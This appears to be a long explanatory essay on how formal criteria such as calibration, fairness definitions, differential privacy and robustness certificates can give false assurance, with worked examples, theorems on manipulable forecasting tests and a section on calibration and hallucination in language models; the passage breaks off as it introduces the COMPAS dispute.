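# When a formally defined failure criterion gives false assurance about alignment

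## What a formal failure criterion is, and when passing one misleads

A formal failure criterion is a mathematical condition that a system either meets or fails, meant to represent a concern about the system. Statisticians have such criteria for forecasts. Computer scientists have them for decisions that treat groups unfairly, published statistics that reveal private information about people, and image classifiers that can be fooled by a small change to a picture. Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, would like to have them too. Meeting a criterion shows, sometimes by proof, that a system does not fail in the stated way, but the system may still have the problem that the criterion was meant to represent.

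Suppose rain falls on half the days in a town, and the local forecaster announces a 50 per cent chance of rain every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because half the days with a 50 per cent forecast are wet, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, compare this forecaster with a second one in a place where wet and dry days alternate. The second announces a 100 per cent chance before every wet day and 0 per cent before every dry one. Both earn a calibration score of zero, the best possible. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) works through a similar pair of forecasters and traces the argument to statisticians writing around 1980.

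The Brier score does distinguish the two forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so the perfect forecaster scores 0 and the one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Foster and Hart write it as the sum of the calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the weather is among days that received the same forecast. They also mention a forecast of 75 per cent before every wet day and 25 per cent before every dry day. Judging by calibration alone would reject this more useful forecast in favour of always saying 50 per cent. Its calibration score is 1/16, but it sorts the days perfectly, so its Brier score is also 1/16, a quarter of the other forecast's.

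Calibration is still useful. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) proves that if forecasts are calibrated on each set of events that matter equally to someone, the total benefit that person should expect equals the total they get. Suppose a street vendor loses £100 on every wet day, and the forecasts for 100 days add up to 50 days of rain. The vendor can correctly budget for a loss of £5,000, but can't use the forecasts to choose which mornings to stay at home.

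### The concern, the criterion and the step between them

A formal criterion is easy to confuse with the concern it stands for and with the inference people draw when it is met. The concern is the harm that someone wants to rule out, such as forecasts that leave people unable to plan. The criterion is the condition that stands for that concern, in this case calibration. The inference is that the forecasts are good because the forecaster is calibrated. False assurance is believing that conclusion because the criterion is met, when the conclusion is false.

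Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe the same gap using the social sciences' distinction between a construct (the thing of interest, often unobservable) and its operationalization (the procedure that produces a number for it). They think computer scientists tend to treat the two as the same. They fear that one consequence is that once a system is labeled "fair" because it satisfies some definition of fairness, other people will adopt it without looking further.

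The main reason to formalize a worry is that it is hard to hold anyone to an informal promise. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney re-identified individuals in public datasets. A general assurance that data are anonymous gives nobody a way to tell in advance whether this can happen. With an exact definition, a mathematician can prove that a method satisfies it, an auditor can look for violations, a customer can compare two products, and a legislator can write the requirement into law. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody could re-identify a person in a database, and in March 2025 it published guidelines to help organizations judge such claims. In the 2023 draft, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near and Darais hoped for a standard that would eventually allow certification.

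*Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani et al., 2022) calls the whole approach misguided, because the definitions are imperfect stand-ins for human values and create the impression that engineers have taken care of those values. The concern about false impressions seems right. But the imperfection of the definitions proves less than the paper suggests, since a condition that rules out one real harm is worth having even if it leaves others untouched. The damage comes from inferring that a system that meets the definition also respects the values behind it, which the people who wrote the definition often never claimed.

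### The criteria

In the formulas below, Y is the actual outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), Ŷ is the system's decision (1 for yes, 0 for no), and A is the group a person belongs to. The vertical bar means "given that".

Calibration requires that among all cases given probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of them:

P(Y = 1 | forecast = p) = p, for every p that the forecaster uses.

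If a bank gives 100 borrowers a 30 per cent chance of default, 30 of them should default. Calibration within groups asks for the same thing in each group separately:

P(Y = 1 | forecast = p, A = a) = p, for every p and every group a.

Say 50 of those borrowers live in the north, where 20 default, and 50 in the south, where 10 do. The forecast is right overall, but it is ten points too low for northerners and ten too high for southerners. Whether a forecast passes therefore depends on which cases the examiner groups together. *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster who always predicts a 50 per cent chance of rain. If wet and dry days alternate, that forecaster passes when all days are counted but fails badly on the odd-numbered days, when it always rains.

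Demographic parity requires an equal rate of favourable decisions across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), for all groups a and b.

A lender who approves 60 of 200 northern applicants and 30 of 100 southern ones satisfies demographic parity, because the approval rate is 30 per cent in both groups. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, point out that the outcome, Y, does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference who would have repaid. It also follows that when two groups have different base rates (the share of a group in which the outcome occurs), even a lender with perfect foresight fails demographic parity.

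Equalized odds brings the real outcome back in. It requires equal error rates across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

For y = 0, equalized odds requires the groups to have equal false positive rates, the share wrongly flagged among people without the outcome. For y = 1, it requires equal shares correctly flagged among people with the outcome, and so equal false negative rates. For example, suppose a medical test is used in two towns of 1,000 people each. In the first town, 100 people are ill, and the test flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 healthy people. In the second, 20 are ill, and the test flags 16 of them along with 98 of the 980 healthy people. Both towns have a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a false negative rate of 20 per cent, so equalized odds holds.

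Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, is a condition on the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. Near and Darais put the idea in everyday terms: the result will be about the same whether or not you contribute your data. Formally, a randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

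P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε makes it stronger. Suppose a survey asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each person secretly uses a random device to answer truthfully three times in four and falsely otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. Anyone reading a single answer learns a little but can't be sure of that person's true answer. At ε = 10 the permitted factor is about 22,000, so an output that had one chance in 25,000 without a person's record could have an 88 per cent chance with it.

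Delta (δ) is an additional allowance, and the version with δ = 0 is called pure differential privacy. People usually choose a delta small enough to be harmless, but a delta that only seems small enough can allow a serious breach. Suppose a statistician picks one of 10,000 people at random and publishes that person's entire record. The procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, because each person's risk is only 1 in 10,000, yet it completely exposes someone every time.

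The privacy unit is whatever counts as one unit of data, such as a person, a device or a single message. If the unit is a message and ε = 1, someone who wrote 20 messages has a combined guarantee of only ε = 20, which allows their messages to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 485 million. Near and Darais warn against comparing two guarantees by epsilon alone when their deltas or privacy units differ. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which deals with the 2020 US census, covers six versions of the definition and treats as a common mistake the idea that a single number must sum up the protection.

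A robustness certificate, finally, answers the worry about adversarial examples, inputs that somebody altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. It is a proof that a classifier f gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input x:

f(x′) = f(x), for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

Here d is the distance measure and r is the radius. A toy classifier shows how the guarantee depends on d. It takes two numbers, computes 2x₁ + x₂ − 3, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. At the input (2, 1), the total is 2. If d is the largest change to either number, a change of size r can lower the total by at most 3r, so the output provably stays the same for any r below 0.67. If d is ordinary straight-line distance, the total can fall by at most 2.24r, and the guarantee holds up to 0.89. Lowering both numbers by 0.65 is within the first guarantee but outside the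 second, because the straight-line length of that change is 0.92. A claim such as "certified to radius 0.6" therefore has no meaning unless it specifies the distance measure.

### Where the inference breaks

The step from "criterion met" to "concern dealt with" can fail in at least these ways:

- The criterion covers only part of the concern, as when a statistics office publishes differentially private tables and thieves copy the raw records from its server.
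- It uses the wrong unit, group or distance: a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to any viewer, yet many of its pixel values may have changed a great deal.
- Its parameter is too loose to mean anything, which is the trouble with a very large epsilon.
- A useless or harmful system also meets it, like the forecaster who always says 50 per cent or the statistician who publishes one random person's file.
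- It assumes something false about the world, for instance that everyone who commits a crime gets arrested and nobody else does.

These overlap in practice, and a single system can go wrong in several of them at once.

A formal criterion can leave much of a concern uncovered, and fairness is the clearest example. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, collects six accounts of why discrimination is wrong and treats none as complete. Discrimination may rely on traits irrelevant to the job, rely on needlessly coarse generalizations, come from prejudice, demean people, penalize them for things they cannot control, or add a new disadvantage to an old injustice. Demographic parity and equalized odds use only decisions, outcomes and group labels. A hiring manager who despises one group but hires from it at the required rate therefore produces the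 same figures as a manager who has no such prejudice.

The last item on the list is the hardest to spot by checking the mathematics, because the assumption is usually built into the data before any formula is applied. Jacobs and Wallach retell a case that Human Rights Watch reported from the British benefits system, Universal Credit. The system measured income over a rolling month that began when a person made a claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and get a smaller benefit. The system added the payments correctly, but its designers had assumed that one such month contains one month's pay.

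Two other situations look similar but need different remedies. In the first, someone claims to meet a criterion but doesn't, perhaps because the code that adds the random noise has a bug. Near and Darais say that differential privacy, like cryptography, is easy to get wrong, and they advise people to use existing software libraries. The premise of the inference is false in this case, and better testing can reveal that. In the second, several criteria cannot all be met at once. The medical test above has equal error rates in both towns, but a positive result means a 47 per cent chance of illness in the first town and a 14 per cent chance in the second. Datta and colleagues count more than 21 formal definitions of fairness, which leaves plenty of room for conflict. Jacobs and Wallach regard such conflicts as disputes about values expressed in mathematical terms. Choosing openly between two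 criteria misleads nobody, but a vendor misleads people by reporting only the one the system passed.

### Construct validity

Whether the inference is sound is a question of what social scientists call construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same answer. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos heavy is reliable but inaccurate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies both ideas to language models that grade other models' work, and links validity to systematic error and reliability to random error.

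Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. One of their running examples illustrates most of them: the "value-added" models that many US school districts use to score teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. In the version they examine, a pupil's score is roughly the district average plus the weighted effects of the pupil's present and past teachers. This looks reasonable at first sight, so the model has face validity. Content validity depends on whether the measure covers the whole construct, and much of teaching never shows up in a test score. Convergent validity depends on whether the measure agrees with other sound measures, but one fifth-grade teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Discriminant validity concerns whether the measure is tracking something else. Scores were consistently lower for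 teachers in schools with more pupils who were poor, non-white or still learning English, and Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that this reflects social inequality than that the better teachers all work elsewhere.

Predictive validity concerns whether the measure forecasts related facts, and hypothesis validity concerns whether it supports what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct. These scores were unlikely to do either well because they were unreliable. A respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Consequential validity, the seventh aspect, concerns what happens when people use the scores, and districts used these to decide which teachers kept their jobs.

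Jacobs and Wallach insist that construct validity is a matter of degree, which people support by argument and can never fully settle. A formal criterion, by contrast, is either met or not. Even a rigorous proof that a system meets the criterion leaves open whether the criterion captures alignment, and the evidence for that is ordinary and disputable. Jacobs and Wallach also warn that checking a measure against others with the same flaw produces a false sense of security. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, counts new arrests as new crimes. Its scores would probably agree well with those of any other tool that does the same, but that agreement would provide no evidence about crimes that never led to an arrest.

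### Goodhart's law

A measure can also be sound at first and become unreliable later. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is liable to break down as soon as officials try to use it for control. In the broader version most people know, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits this rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997) describes the "audit explosion", the spread of procedures for evaluating performance, and its effects on British universities.

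Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, state the law in a form that fits pass-or-fail criteria. A regulator cares about a goal G but can act only on a proxy M, so it permits everything for which M is at least some threshold c. They then distinguish four ways the link between M and G can fail.

The simplest, which they call regressional, can occur without any bad behaviour. If M is G plus random error, then selecting for high M also selects for lucky errors. When G and the error both follow a standard bell curve, a system that scores M = 4 has an average G of only 2. In the extremal form, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In the causal form, someone acts on the measure directly, as when a teacher raises M by altering grades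 without teaching anything. The adversarial form involves another party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the possibly legendary story of the British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The value-added scores also had an effect of this kind, as schools manipulated their figures and teachers taught to the test.

How bad this gets depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, M equals G plus error, and finds that with bell-curve errors the law is weak, meaning that pushing M ever higher becomes a poor way to raise G but does not lower it. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the law is strong, meaning that among the very highest scorers on M, a higher score goes with a lower G. A strict threshold would then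 admit worse systems than a lenient one, the opposite of what most regulators would assume.

Goodhart's law and false assurance are related but separate. The law applies when people optimize for a measure that used to work, but false assurance can arise without either condition. The forecaster who always says 50 per cent can be calibrated without trying to be, and the Universal Credit rule mismeasured people's income from the day it came into force, even though no claimant was gaming it. Still, people write formal criteria for others to meet, so a criterion is a target from the start. Weerts and colleagues argue that software that optimizes accuracy subject to a fairness constraint makes sense only if the constraint is exempt from Goodhart's law, and they think fairness measures are particularly sensitive to the law. In their lending example, a loan harms a borrower who goes on to default,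 so a bank that equalizes approval rates by lending to people who can't repay meets the target but harms the group the target was supposed to help.

Calibration is vulnerable in the same way. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does, and Foster and Hart add that anyone who only ran such a procedure would have to ignore what they knew about the weather. A weather service that paid its staff by calibration score would be paying them to ignore that knowledge.

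## Theorems on calibration: passing the test without knowledge

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging weather forecasters by calibration. Someone who says 50 per cent every day passes only where half the days are wet, but a forecaster can pass the test without knowing anything about the local climate. The earliest result, however, seemed to show that the test was too hard.

No deterministic forecasting rule can be calibrated against every sequence of weather, a point that Foster and Hart trace to Dawid, to a 1985 paper by Oakes, and to Foster and Vohra. With a deterministic rule, anyone who has the rule and the weather record can work out the next forecast. For any such rule, there is therefore a sequence in which it rains on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50 per cent. Each forecast is then off by at least 50 points, and the calibration score never falls below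 0.25.

### A game against Nature

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game in which an imaginary opponent, Nature, picks the sequence of wet and dry days and the forecaster picks a method. If the method is deterministic, Nature wins with the trick above. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who may randomize can win by bringing the stated probabilities as close as they like to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence Nature picks. The forecaster needs no assumptions about the weather, only a log of past forecasts and weather and a source of random numbers.

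One short proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It fixes the number of days and allows only a finite list of forecasts, such as 5, 15, 25 per cent and so on. If Nature had to start by revealing its plan, a plan that might involve chance, the forecaster could work out the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest allowed forecast. Over many days the frequencies of rain would be close to the forecasts, so the forecaster has a good reply to every plan. By the minimax theorem, a player who can secure a result by replying to a known plan can also secure it without knowing the plan, by randomizing in the right way. Some random forecasting method therefore does well against every plan, and so against every sequence of rainy and dry days.

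That argument shows that a method exists without showing what it looks like. A crude one needs only two forecasts, 25 and 75 per cent. Its aim is modest: rain on no more than half of the 25 per cent days and on at least half of the 75 per cent days. The forecaster keeps two tallies. The surplus is the number of wet days beyond half among the 25 per cent days, and the shortfall is the number of wet days missing from half among the 75 per cent days. The rule is:

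- If the surplus is zero or less, announce 25 per cent.
- If the surplus is above zero and the shortfall is not, announce 75 per cent.
- If both are above zero, announce 75 per cent with probability surplus ÷ (surplus + shortfall), and otherwise 25 per cent.

Here are four days against an opponent who knows the rule but can't see the random draw:

| Day | Surplus | Shortfall | Chance of announcing 75% | Forecast | Weather |
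|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | wet |
| 2 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 75% | dry |
| 3 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 25% | wet |
| 4 | 1 | ½ | ⅔ | 75% | wet |

On the first two days Nature can predict the forecast and chooses the weather that makes it look bad. From then on Nature has to guess. On day 4, rain has a two-thirds chance of cutting the shortfall to 0 and a one-third chance of raising the surplus to 1½. Dry weather has a two-thirds chance of raising the shortfall to 1 and a one-third chance of cutting the surplus to ½. Either way, the expected sum of the squared tallies rises from 1.25 to 1.5, so Nature gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

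The same holds on every later day. The expected sum of the squares of the positive tallies grows by at most a quarter a day, whatever Nature does. After 10,000 days it is at most 2,500, so neither tally is typically much above 50. If 5,000 of those days had a 25 per cent forecast, it rained on at most roughly 51 per cent of them. A forecaster who uses more forecasts, spaced more closely, can balance each against its neighbour in the same way and get much tighter results, given enough days.

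Foster and Hart prove that a skilled forecaster can add calibration without giving up skill. Suppose only 40 per cent of a forecaster's 70 per cent days have been wet. Each time they are about to say 70 per cent, they can instead announce the share of wet days among their earlier 70 per cent days. In the long run this lowers their Brier score by their full calibration score, whatever the weather. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", and a randomized version also guarantees that the new forecasts are calibrated.

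### Experts who know the test

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, proved that a very wide class of tests, not just calibration, can fail to expose a forecaster who knows nothing. In their setting, Alice tests Bob, who claims to be an expert. Bob may know nothing about the weather, but he knows how Alice will test him.

The first test is easy. Alice compares Bob's average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. Bob says 50 per cent on the first day. After that he says 100 per cent whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days, and 0 per cent whenever they add up to more. Their sum then never differs from the number of wet days by more than half a day. After 1,000 days his average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the actual frequency of rain, and he hasn't needed to randomize.

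Bob can pass any test that meets the general theorem's two conditions, even if he knows nothing. First, the test must be unlikely to reject an expert who reports the true probabilities, whatever those are. Second, it must be "future-independent", meaning that Alice uses only the weather so far and the forecasts Bob actually made along the way. If a truthful expert would pass with probability at least 95 per cent, Bob can pass with a probability as close to 95 per cent as he likes, on every possible sequence. He makes one random choice among theories at the start, and more data does not help Alice. The reasoning is similar to that in the game against Nature. Bob would pass against any process he knew by telling the truth, so some random mixture of theories passes against all of them.

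It is fair to require Alice to assume nothing about the weather. If she knew, for example, that every day had the same independent chance of rain, she could estimate that chance herself and wouldn't need Bob.

This theorem doesn't apply to the Brier score, but only because the score fails the theorem's first condition. Suppose Alice rejects anyone who scores above 0.1. In a climate where rain is a coin toss, she would reject an expert who correctly says 50 per cent every day, since nobody can reliably score below 0.25 in the long run. The Brier score is good for comparing two forecasters on the same days, but with only one forecaster, Alice can't tell whether a high score is due to the expert's ignorance or an unpredictable climate.

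Tests that Bob can't manipulate do exist. Dekel and Feinberg proved this in 2006 using the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets, and Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed one in *A nonmanipulable test*. But Bob must give Alice a complete theory at the start, with a probability of rain for the next day after every possible history. Alice can then use predictions like "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after" before anyone knows whether it will rain tomorrow. For 30 days of wet or dry weather, a complete theory contains more than a billion probabilities. An expert whose method is a computer program could hand over the program, but someone who only announces one forecast a day doesn't give Alice these conditional predictions.

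These results all concern forecasters who set out to pass. Calibration is still some evidence of competence in an honest forecaster who wasn't aiming for it, because careless probabilities often fail the test.

### No harm on average, harm within groups

Calibration also has a real benefit for people who act on predictions. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is at least some threshold t. Medical statisticians score such a policy by its net benefit:

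net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. The threshold expresses how bad a needless treatment is. At t = 10 per cent, one needless treatment cancels a ninth of the gain from a necessary one.

Van Calster and colleagues proved in 2016 that using a calibrated model to decide whom to treat is, on average, never worse than treating everyone or no one. Hoessly (2026) gives a short argument for this in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*. Patients above the treatment threshold t each have a predicted risk of at least t. If the model is calibrated, their expected rate of disease equals the average of their predictions, so it is also at least t, and treating them does at least as well as leaving them untreated. By the same reasoning, leaving patients below the threshold untreated does at least as well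 as treating them.

This guarantee is weak. A model that gives every patient the average risk is calibrated, and it meets the guarantee by recommending treatment for everyone or no one. The guarantee is also hard to use, because it concerns expected rates, not the rates a hospital observes. Hoessly points out that models with numerical inputs often give each patient a unique prediction, which leaves no group of patients with the same prediction to check.

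The guarantee also holds only for the population as a whole. Hoessly gives an example with 50 men and 50 women, a threshold of 50 per cent, and a model that makes just two predictions:

| Group | Predicted risk | Patients | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

The model is calibrated. Doctors should expect 40 of the 50 patients at 80 per cent to be sick (4 men and 36 women), and 10 of the 50 at 20 per cent (4 men and 6 women). At this threshold a needless treatment cancels a necessary one. Using the model means treating only the 80 per cent group, where 40 patients are sick and 10 are not, so its score is 40 − 10 = 30. Treating everyone and treating no one both score 0.

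Yet it does harm in both groups. The doctors treat 10 men, only 4 of whom are sick, so the men as a group would be better off untreated. They treat 40 women for a score of 36 − 4 = 32, but treating all 50 would score 42 − 8 = 34. A doctor who ignored the model and treated every woman and no man would therefore score 34 in total, compared with 30 for the doctors who use it.

The standard repair is multicalibration, which computer scientists introduced in 2018 for fairness across many groups. It requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. If the collection contains men and women, Hoessly's model fails, because the men with a predicted risk of 80 per cent have an actual risk of 40 per cent. A model that predicted 40 and 10 per cent for the men and 90 and 60 per cent for the women would pass, and would lead the doctors to treat all the women and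 none of the men. The no-harm argument then applies to each sex separately.

A multicalibrated predictor can also be more useful than one that is only calibrated. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) surveys work showing that, with a rich enough collection of groups, such a predictor does about as well as the best rule in a benchmark class. This holds at once for many users who weigh errors differently, such as one deciding whether to carry an umbrella and another deciding whether to hold a party outdoors. But somebody has to choose the collection, and the available data and computing power limit the choice. If the people at risk don't match any group in the collection, the multicalibration guarantee doesn't cover them.

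### Predictions that change the outcome

In the examples so far, the forecast has not affected whether it rains or who falls ill. But doctors use medical predictions to choose treatments, and treatments change outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can make a harmful model look accurate.

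The main example is palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

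Here is an invented example of what happens to the accuracy figures. A hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. The treatment makes no difference to survival in the slow group but saves 20 people in the fast group, so once the hospital follows the model, 60 of the slow group still survive but only 20 of the fast group do.

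The AUC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model looks better even though twenty more people have died.

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found such cases at ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They also found that the AUC falls when doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them effectively, because fewer of those patients then have the bad outcome. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

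A calibration check does detect the change in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicted 40 per cent survival for fast tumours and the rate is now 20. But the check would also fail if survival had improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment policy did not change or the treatment has no effect. If the prediction for a group equals both its old survival rate and its new one, the two rates must be the same. A regulator who required calibration before and after deployment would therefore reject any model that changed a group's survival rate.

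The proofs assume a very simple world:

- The treatment, the outcome and the patient feature in the model each take only two values.
- Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- Afterwards they treat exactly those patients whose prediction is above a threshold, which includes some patients and excludes others.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

The calibration result depends heavily on the two-valued feature. With more features, many different patients can share one prediction, and a model could stay calibrated while helping some of them and hurting others, if the gains and losses cancel. Stable calibration would then be even less informative.

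This doesn't contradict the no-harm theorem, because net benefit assigns the same gain to every sick patient who gets treated. In the radiotherapy example, the patients with the best predicted survival gained least from treatment, so a good estimate of survival was the wrong basis for the decision. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the decision itself, ideally in a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers get the model and then compares patient outcomes between the two groups.

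### Language models

A language model is a probability distribution over text, so it too can be calibrated, but calibration can conflict with what people want from the model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a calibrated model must produce false statements of certain kinds at a certain rate. The result is about base models, which have only gone through pretraining, the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text.

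Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to facts rather than words. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, is naturally calibrated word by word but mostly produces gibberish. Under their definition, a model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the pieces of information it generates with probability z each make up, on average, a fraction z of naturally occurring text.

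Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. Imagine 10,000 posts about lunches, of which 5,000 report something that appears nowhere else in the data. A classic estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, takes the share of items seen exactly once as the probability that the next item will be new. So about half of all future posts would report lunches that the model has never seen. To match that, a calibrated model has to devote about half of its output to unseen lunches. Nothing in the data separates the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of that half will be false. With 99 per cent probability,

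hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The corrections shrink as the training set grows and as the ratio of possible falsehoods to truths rises. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document has at most one such fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It does not cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known books. Kalai and Vempala also say that hallucination is not inevitable, since later training can reduce it while making the model somewhat less calibrated.

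*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". It shows that a base model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate at the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, less a term for miscalibration. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The form of calibration needed is so weak that a model satisfies it by giving every possible string the same probability.

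"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that errors are inevitable only for base models, since a database of answers with a calculator attached never hallucinates if it says "I don't know" to every question it can't answer. The paper attributes the persistence of hallucination after further training to the way developers grade models. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses gets a higher score than one that admits ignorance.

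The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), explicitly concludes that a well-aligned model should not hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated in this sense. It also reports an experiment with four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so it would hurt a model's score on an ordinary leaderboard. When the researchers included the error penalty in each question and scored accordingly, the same kind of double-checking improved every model's score. With a penalty of three points or more per error, all four models scored below zero without double-checking, while never answering would have scored zero.

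Giving up calibration is not enough to stop hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's framework to trace hallucination to what they call innovation, the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. Calibration with enough unseen facts implies innovation, and innovation implies hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data alone does not fix this. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the framework defines a "fact" as a statement that the source of the training data could have produced. If a model trained on Wikipedia states something true but absent from Wikipedia, that counts as a hallucination.

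Experiments also indicate that how a model becomes miscalibrated affects how much it hallucinates. In the simulations of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeats that set-up and finds a modest, uneven reduction. Adding the random noise used in differentially private training also damaged calibration, but hallucinations increased steadily with the noise. This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's inequality, in which miscalibration lowers the minimum rate of hallucination but does not itself lower the actual rate.

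Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to take the opposite view in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, arguing that confident hallucination is a kind of miscalibration and that developers should make calibration a main target. Most of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "calibration". A model that has no idea when someone was born can be calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if it picks each of the 365 dates equally often and states its pick without qualification, even though it will nearly always be wrong. Hu and colleagues want the model's confidence to match its chance of being right. A model could meet that standard, without misleading anyone, by giving the same date and adding that it had about a 0.3 per cent chance of being correct.

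However, confidence that is calibrated on average can still be badly miscalibrated on one topic. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) therefore applies multicalibration to a system that predicts whether an answer from Qwen3-8B is a hallucination. The paper groups answers by topic and by features of the model's written reasoning, and measures calibration error on the worst topic as well as on average.

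## Theorems on fairness criteria: conflicts and unfair ways to comply

Calibration was also central to the best-known dispute about whether an algorithm is fair. COMPAS, the tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of the scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that they were biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

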